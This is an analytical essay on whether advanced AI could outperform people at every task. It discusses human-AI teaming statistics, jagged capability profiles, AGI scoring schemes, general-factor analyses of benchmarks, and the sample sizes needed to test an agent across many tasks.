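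### Why people can spoil the work of an inefficient AI

An AI can be inefficient relative to a person even when that person's help makes its results worse. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 medical questions right, and a doctor reviews its answers and overrules it 70 times. She corrects 20 mistakes but changes 50 correct answers to wrong ones, so the team gets 870 right. Suppose also that she was certain in 12 of the 70 cases and was right in 10 of those 12. If she had overruled the AI only when she was certain, the team would have got 908 right, eight more than the AI alone.

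Doctors might learn to do this if they found out which of their corrections were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave people little opportunity to learn, for example by never telling them the outcomes. Studies that did tell them showed somewhat better teamwork, though the paper describes this result as tentative. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points to another difficulty. People and AI often rely on the same literature and assumptions, so they make the same mistakes and the person can't correct the AI's.

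A better test would record the AI's decision first, then the person's correction and how sure she is of it, and score both the decision and the correction. As with forecasts, she should set her rule for intervening before anyone knows the results. Suppose that whenever she overrules the AI, exactly one of them is right, and she is right 60% of the time. Showing that she does better than 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting her advantage, takes about 150 corrections. If she overrules one decision in 20, the test needs about 3,000 decisions.

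Few experiments are that large, so a failure to find any benefit from human help is often weak evidence that the AI is efficient.

### Choices that nobody can judge

People can test a choice that is too complicated to judge directly, as long as its result is easy to check. For example, they can verify AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices in 48 scalar multiplications without understanding how AlphaEvolve found it. Similarly, an opponent trained to win can expose a weakness that no expert had noticed from studying the moves.

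When the results of an AI's choices are slow or noisy, contradictions among its judgments can still reveal an error, as they did in the chess program that Fluri and colleagues tested. A contradiction proves that the program misjudged something, but not that it chose a worse move than people would have.

An AI's choice can also be tested against the one it makes after a longer search, but the later choice is sometimes worse. The test usually works in the chess endgames, where more search removed most of Leela's mistakes. In the Go puzzles, however, KataGo sometimes switched from a winning move to a losing one as it searched further, and without the exact solver, the switch would have looked like a correction.

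These methods are of little use for a company's ten-year strategy or a government's decision to go to war, because nobody can replay such decisions. Researchers can instead test the same system on smaller, similar decisions, such as those in running a simulated firm for a year, and ask experienced managers to improve on its choices. If the managers succeed, there is good reason to expect foreseeable mistakes in the larger decision too. If they fail, the larger decision may still contain such mistakes, because the simulation may have left out whatever would cause them.

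## Whether superhuman performance is uniform across tasks

Most tests of an agent's choices cover one kind of task, such as chess endgames or matrix multiplication, and nobody can test every task. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would be efficient at all tasks therefore has to generalize from a few, usually by assuming that an agent far better than people in general would be better at every task. This inference is safer when the agent's lead over people varies less from task to task.

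### A toy model

Let an agent's lead over the best people at task $i$ be

$$L_i = m + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $m$ is the agent's average lead, and $\varepsilon_i$ is drawn independently for each task from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The agent beats people on task $i$ when $L_i > 0$. Its chance of winning is $\Phi(m)$ on one task and $\Phi(m)^{1000}$ on all of 1,000 tasks.

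With an average lead of 2, the agent has a 97.7% chance of winning any one task, but only about one chance in ten billion of winning all 1,000, and it loses 23 on average. With a lead of 4, its chance of winning them all is about 97%. The lead it needs grows slowly with the number of tasks. For a million tasks, a lead of about 5.4 gives the same 97% chance.

The leads may also be correlated. For example, an agent that learns unusually fast will probably do better than expected at everything. The table shows the chance of winning all 1,000 tasks when every pair of leads has the same correlation:

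| Average lead | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% | 85% |
| 3 | 26% | 83% | 98% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Correlation concentrates losses in fewer agents, so that many lose no tasks and a few lose hundreds, but the average number of losses is still 23 for a lead of 2. Once researchers have measured a particular agent, its average lead already includes whatever its leads have in common. Whether its superhuman performance is uniform then depends on the ratio of that average to the remaining spread, which has to be about four for 1,000 tasks.

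The model leaves out tasks like tic-tac-toe, where the agent can only tie. It also assumes a bell curve, which makes it extremely rare for the agent to be very weak at a task, so it may greatly overestimate an agent that completely lacks some ability. Efficiency requires more than beating people at a task, so an agent is less likely to be efficient at every task than to beat people at every task.

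### How jagged current systems are

Researchers call an AI's abilities jagged if it performs far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index that is close to the spread in the toy model. They express a model's lead at each task in standard deviations of human performance, cut off at 3 in either direction, and take the standard deviation of these leads:

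$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above people at every task scores zero, and so does one that is equally far below them.

The researchers illustrate the index with only two tasks, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, for an average lead of 0.49 and an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both, with an average lead of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. The average lead therefore rose from a third of the index to one and a half times the index. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, so researchers would have to measure the same quantities on a longer list. They would also have to remove the cut-off, because it hides how far ahead the model is at its best tasks.

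Some gaps are much larger. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual questions, such as how many separate regions or tangled loops a picture contains. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Luck cannot explain a gap this large, though three people make a small comparison group and newer models may do better.

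Performance can also be uneven within one kind of task. Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether a model's results in one of their betting games could be predicted from its results in similar games. They removed the smooth trend and measured the remaining variation relative to how much the payoff varies when both players move at random. This was about 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.17 for Qwen 3.5. A good result in one game is therefore imperfect evidence of how a model will perform in another, even when the rules differ only slightly.

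### The profile in "A Definition of AGI"

The broadest attempt to draw up a list of abilities is by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points:

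| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is capped at 10 points, so the profile shows where a model falls short of an educated adult but not how far ahead it is in other domains. Newer models have also overtaken the ones profiled. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

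Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that the total score can be misleading. A system that scored 90 points but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to make up for a weakness. For example, developers paste an entire codebase into a model's working memory because the model cannot learn the code permanently. This works for short tasks but uses a lot of computation, and the researchers expect it to fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

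Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up points lets a strong domain cancel out a weak one. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, between 0 and 1. If $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ penalise imbalance more, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest domain score. Averaging the result over all $p$ from −1 to 1 reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (by Fourati's slightly different count) to 24%.

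The 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make the result zero for every $p$ of zero or below, so Fourati replaces that score with one in a million. At $p = 0$ this gives 16%, but one in a billion would have given about 8%.

The score in the weakest domain is the right test of a claim about all tasks, since one bad domain makes the claim false. Fourati rejects this score as a measure of progress because it does not change until the weakest domain improves. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on it.

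### One factor behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest, which seems to conflict with jaggedness. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it compared. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly as benchmarks from the same category. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac had earlier found an average correlation of the same size among twelve tests of 591 models.

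Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the 39 benchmarks behind this index and finds that one component accounts for about half of the variation between models. All the benchmarks in this component have positive weights, so it looks like general ability. A much weaker second component mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. Models that score high on it are relatively good at long, practical computer tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics.

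Other analyses find an even larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that it explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that it explains 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the general factor usually explains 40–60%.

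Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Early models were bad at everything and recent ones are good at most things, so any two benchmarks will rank them in much the same order. To reduce this effect, Krakauer compared models from the same period on four benchmarks. The general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 onwards, after developers had begun training models specifically for reasoning. The later group contains only four models, so the decline may be due to chance.

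Even a perfect correlation between test scores would not show that models outperform people on every test. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on a vision test, and 70%, 80% and 90% on a science test. The two tests rank the models identically, and one factor explains all the variation. But if people score 95% on the vision test, all three models are far below them. Factor analysis first subtracts each test's average, so it cannot detect a weakness that all the models share.

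Models do seem to share weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that AI systems differed in overall capability but had roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They tended to be strongest in language, social cognition and knowledge of facts and meanings, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. The general factor is thus evidence that better models tend to be better at most things, a rising $m$ in the toy model, but not that the spread is small.

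### The case that unevenness will last

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI performance to remain uneven across tasks. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI has a different architecture and did not evolve under the pressures that shaped animals. They think AI systems will combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. As long as AI architecture differs from ours, they expect that people will probably still do better at some things. They consider this much more likely than a general superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything.

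A different architecture is a good reason to expect a system to have different strengths and weaknesses from people, but not to expect it to be worse than people at some task. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet it does long division at least as reliably as people do. Whether a strange intelligence is still worse than people at something depends on how far ahead it is on average. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is more convincing about deliberate attacks, because an opponent can look for inputs on which a machine and a person differ. KataGo lost at Go because of a weakness of this kind.

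Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a bizarre mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. This seems right, but if people can foresee even one such mistake, the system is not efficient at every task.

Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, gives more practical reasons to expect unevenness:

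- **Feedback:** Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to score a business strategy or a plan for a child's summer.
- **Context:** A programmer can paste her code into a model, but a university's finance officer relies on outdated guidance, awkward websites and knowing whom to call.
- **Opponents:** A scientist's AI has nobody trying to make it fail, while a military one does.
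- **Physical work:** Some laboratory research requires years of building and adjusting equipment by hand.

The last reason matters less for superintelligence, which is usually defined in terms of cognitive tasks. But if physical tasks count, the gap is large. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

Training may also produce unevenness. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as a fixed budget of changes to a network. In this model, if most of the budget keeps going to a few skills, the gains must be uneven, and improving one skill can hold back others unless they have enough in common. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) gives a small example, in which networks learned to predict the next board in a series. To do this well,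 they had to add up records on the current board. This training gave them only an uneven ability to add, which explained some of their wrong predictions.

### The case that it will disappear

The opposing view is that a system that can learn anything will eventually learn whatever it is bad at. Some results in the same studies support this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points and auditory processing from 0 to 6. Gemini went from well below the human average on visual puzzles to above it in one generation. However, long-term memory storage stayed at zero between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so general improvement does not automatically raise every ability.

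Toner describes a stronger version of this view, in which AI that can do AI research can also do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses. She thinks the people who expect this might be right. Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

A superintelligent agent could quickly correct the weaknesses it can find. Suppose it starts with 23 weak tasks out of 1,000 and has a 50% chance each month of finding and fixing each one that remains. After ten months, there is a 98% chance that none is left. But if it cannot recognise two of the 23 as weaknesses, those two will still be there after ten years. Weaknesses are harder to find if nobody scores the task, or if the failure appears only when an opponent provokes it.

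Epoch distinguishes two possible explanations of the general factor, and much of this disagreement depends on which is right. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who raise it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at many things together only because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

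AI could surpass people on every benchmark in either world, as long as developers keep paying for the improvements. The two worlds would differ on tasks without benchmarks. Performance on these tasks would improve along with everything else in a deep world, but in a contingent world it could remain weak on many of them because no developer, human or AI, had a reason to work on them.

### How to draw the domains

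Whether an agent has a weak domain also depends on how tasks are grouped into domains. The agent with an average lead of 2, for example, loses about 23 of 1,000 tasks. If researchers sort the tasks at random into ten domains of 100 and average the leads in each, the random variation shrinks to a tenth. Every domain then has a lead of about 2, give or take 0.1, so the agent appears superhuman in all of them, though it still loses the same 23 tasks.

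Splitting tasks into narrower ones, by contrast, makes it less likely that an agent beats people at all of them. Morris and colleagues mention psychological frameworks with ten to twenty broad abilities, an American database with 232 work activities, and a European one with about 14,000 skills. In the toy model, an agent with an average lead of 3 would beat people at all of ten abilities with a probability of 99%, at all 232 activities with a probability of 73%, and at all 14,000 skills with a probability of about 1 in 160 million. These figures assume the same spread of leads on every list. In practice, leads probably vary more across narrow skills than across broad abilities, which would make it even less likely that the agent beats people at everything on the longer lists.

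If tasks are divided finely enough, every agent is weak at some of them. For example, each person knows better than any other agent which song is in her head. A critic can also define a domain after seeing the results, so that it contains exactly the tasks the agent lost.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any way of listing and weighting tasks is arbitrary. For any scoring system, someone can design another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem because it depends on the choice of universal machine.

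Efficiency is less vulnerable to this than an average is. Critics may use any rule they choose in advance, so merging tasks cannot hide a foreseeable error. Splitting tasks is also limited, because the 23 lost tasks count as a domain only if somebody could have said beforehand what they had in common. The choice of tasks and the weight given to each error are still arbitrary.

### Designing a measure over "all tasks"

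Researchers who want to measure performance over "all tasks" first need a list of tasks they can sample at random. They might use every task that office workers in Britain completed last year, weighted by the hours it took. This leaves out tasks nobody has yet thought of doing, but it makes clear what the result covers. They also need a comparison group, such as the best specialists in each field with ordinary software and a day per task.

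They can then draw tasks at random and ask the specialists to find a foreseeable error or a better strategy. Suppose they draw 300 and the specialists find nothing. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. It drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If specialists find no failures in 300 tasks, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails at no more than about 1% of tasks. With one failure, the limit would be about 1.6%. If the specialists notice only half of the failures, finding none in 300 tasks gives a limit of about 2%.

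A 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures in a million tasks. To reduce the upper limit on that rate to one in a million, the researchers would need to test about three million tasks without a failure.

Comparing the agent with people separately on each task raises the same problem as trying hundreds of rules on its forecasts. If the agent and people are equally good at all of 1,000 tasks, and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 50 tasks will look like weaknesses of the agent. Dividing the 5% among the 1,000 comparisons prevents most of these false alarms, but keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real weakness then takes about 3.6 times as many attempts per task. Repeating only the suspicious comparisons with fresh attempts may take fewer attempts in total.

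To show that the agent is ahead at every task, all 1,000 comparisons have to succeed. If each has an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, all 1,000 will almost never succeed. Raising the chance that they all succeed to 95% takes about five times as many attempts per task.

Testing an agent on a random sample of tasks reveals almost nothing about its performance on rare ones. If one kind of task makes up one in 100,000 of the population, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including it, so an agent that fails at it every time will nearly always pass the test. Random sampling reveals even less about performance against opponents, because they choose the situation. A random sample of ordinary Go games would hardly ever contain the positions that defeated KataGo, but an opponent who knew the method could bring them about in almost every game.

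The researchers therefore also need people and other AI systems to search deliberately for failures. The researchers cannot estimate the failure rate from these results, because the searchers look only where they expect trouble. A useful report would give the search results separately and state how much effort the search took. For example, it might report no failures in 300 random tasks, and one failure found by twenty specialists who searched for a month with a large computer.
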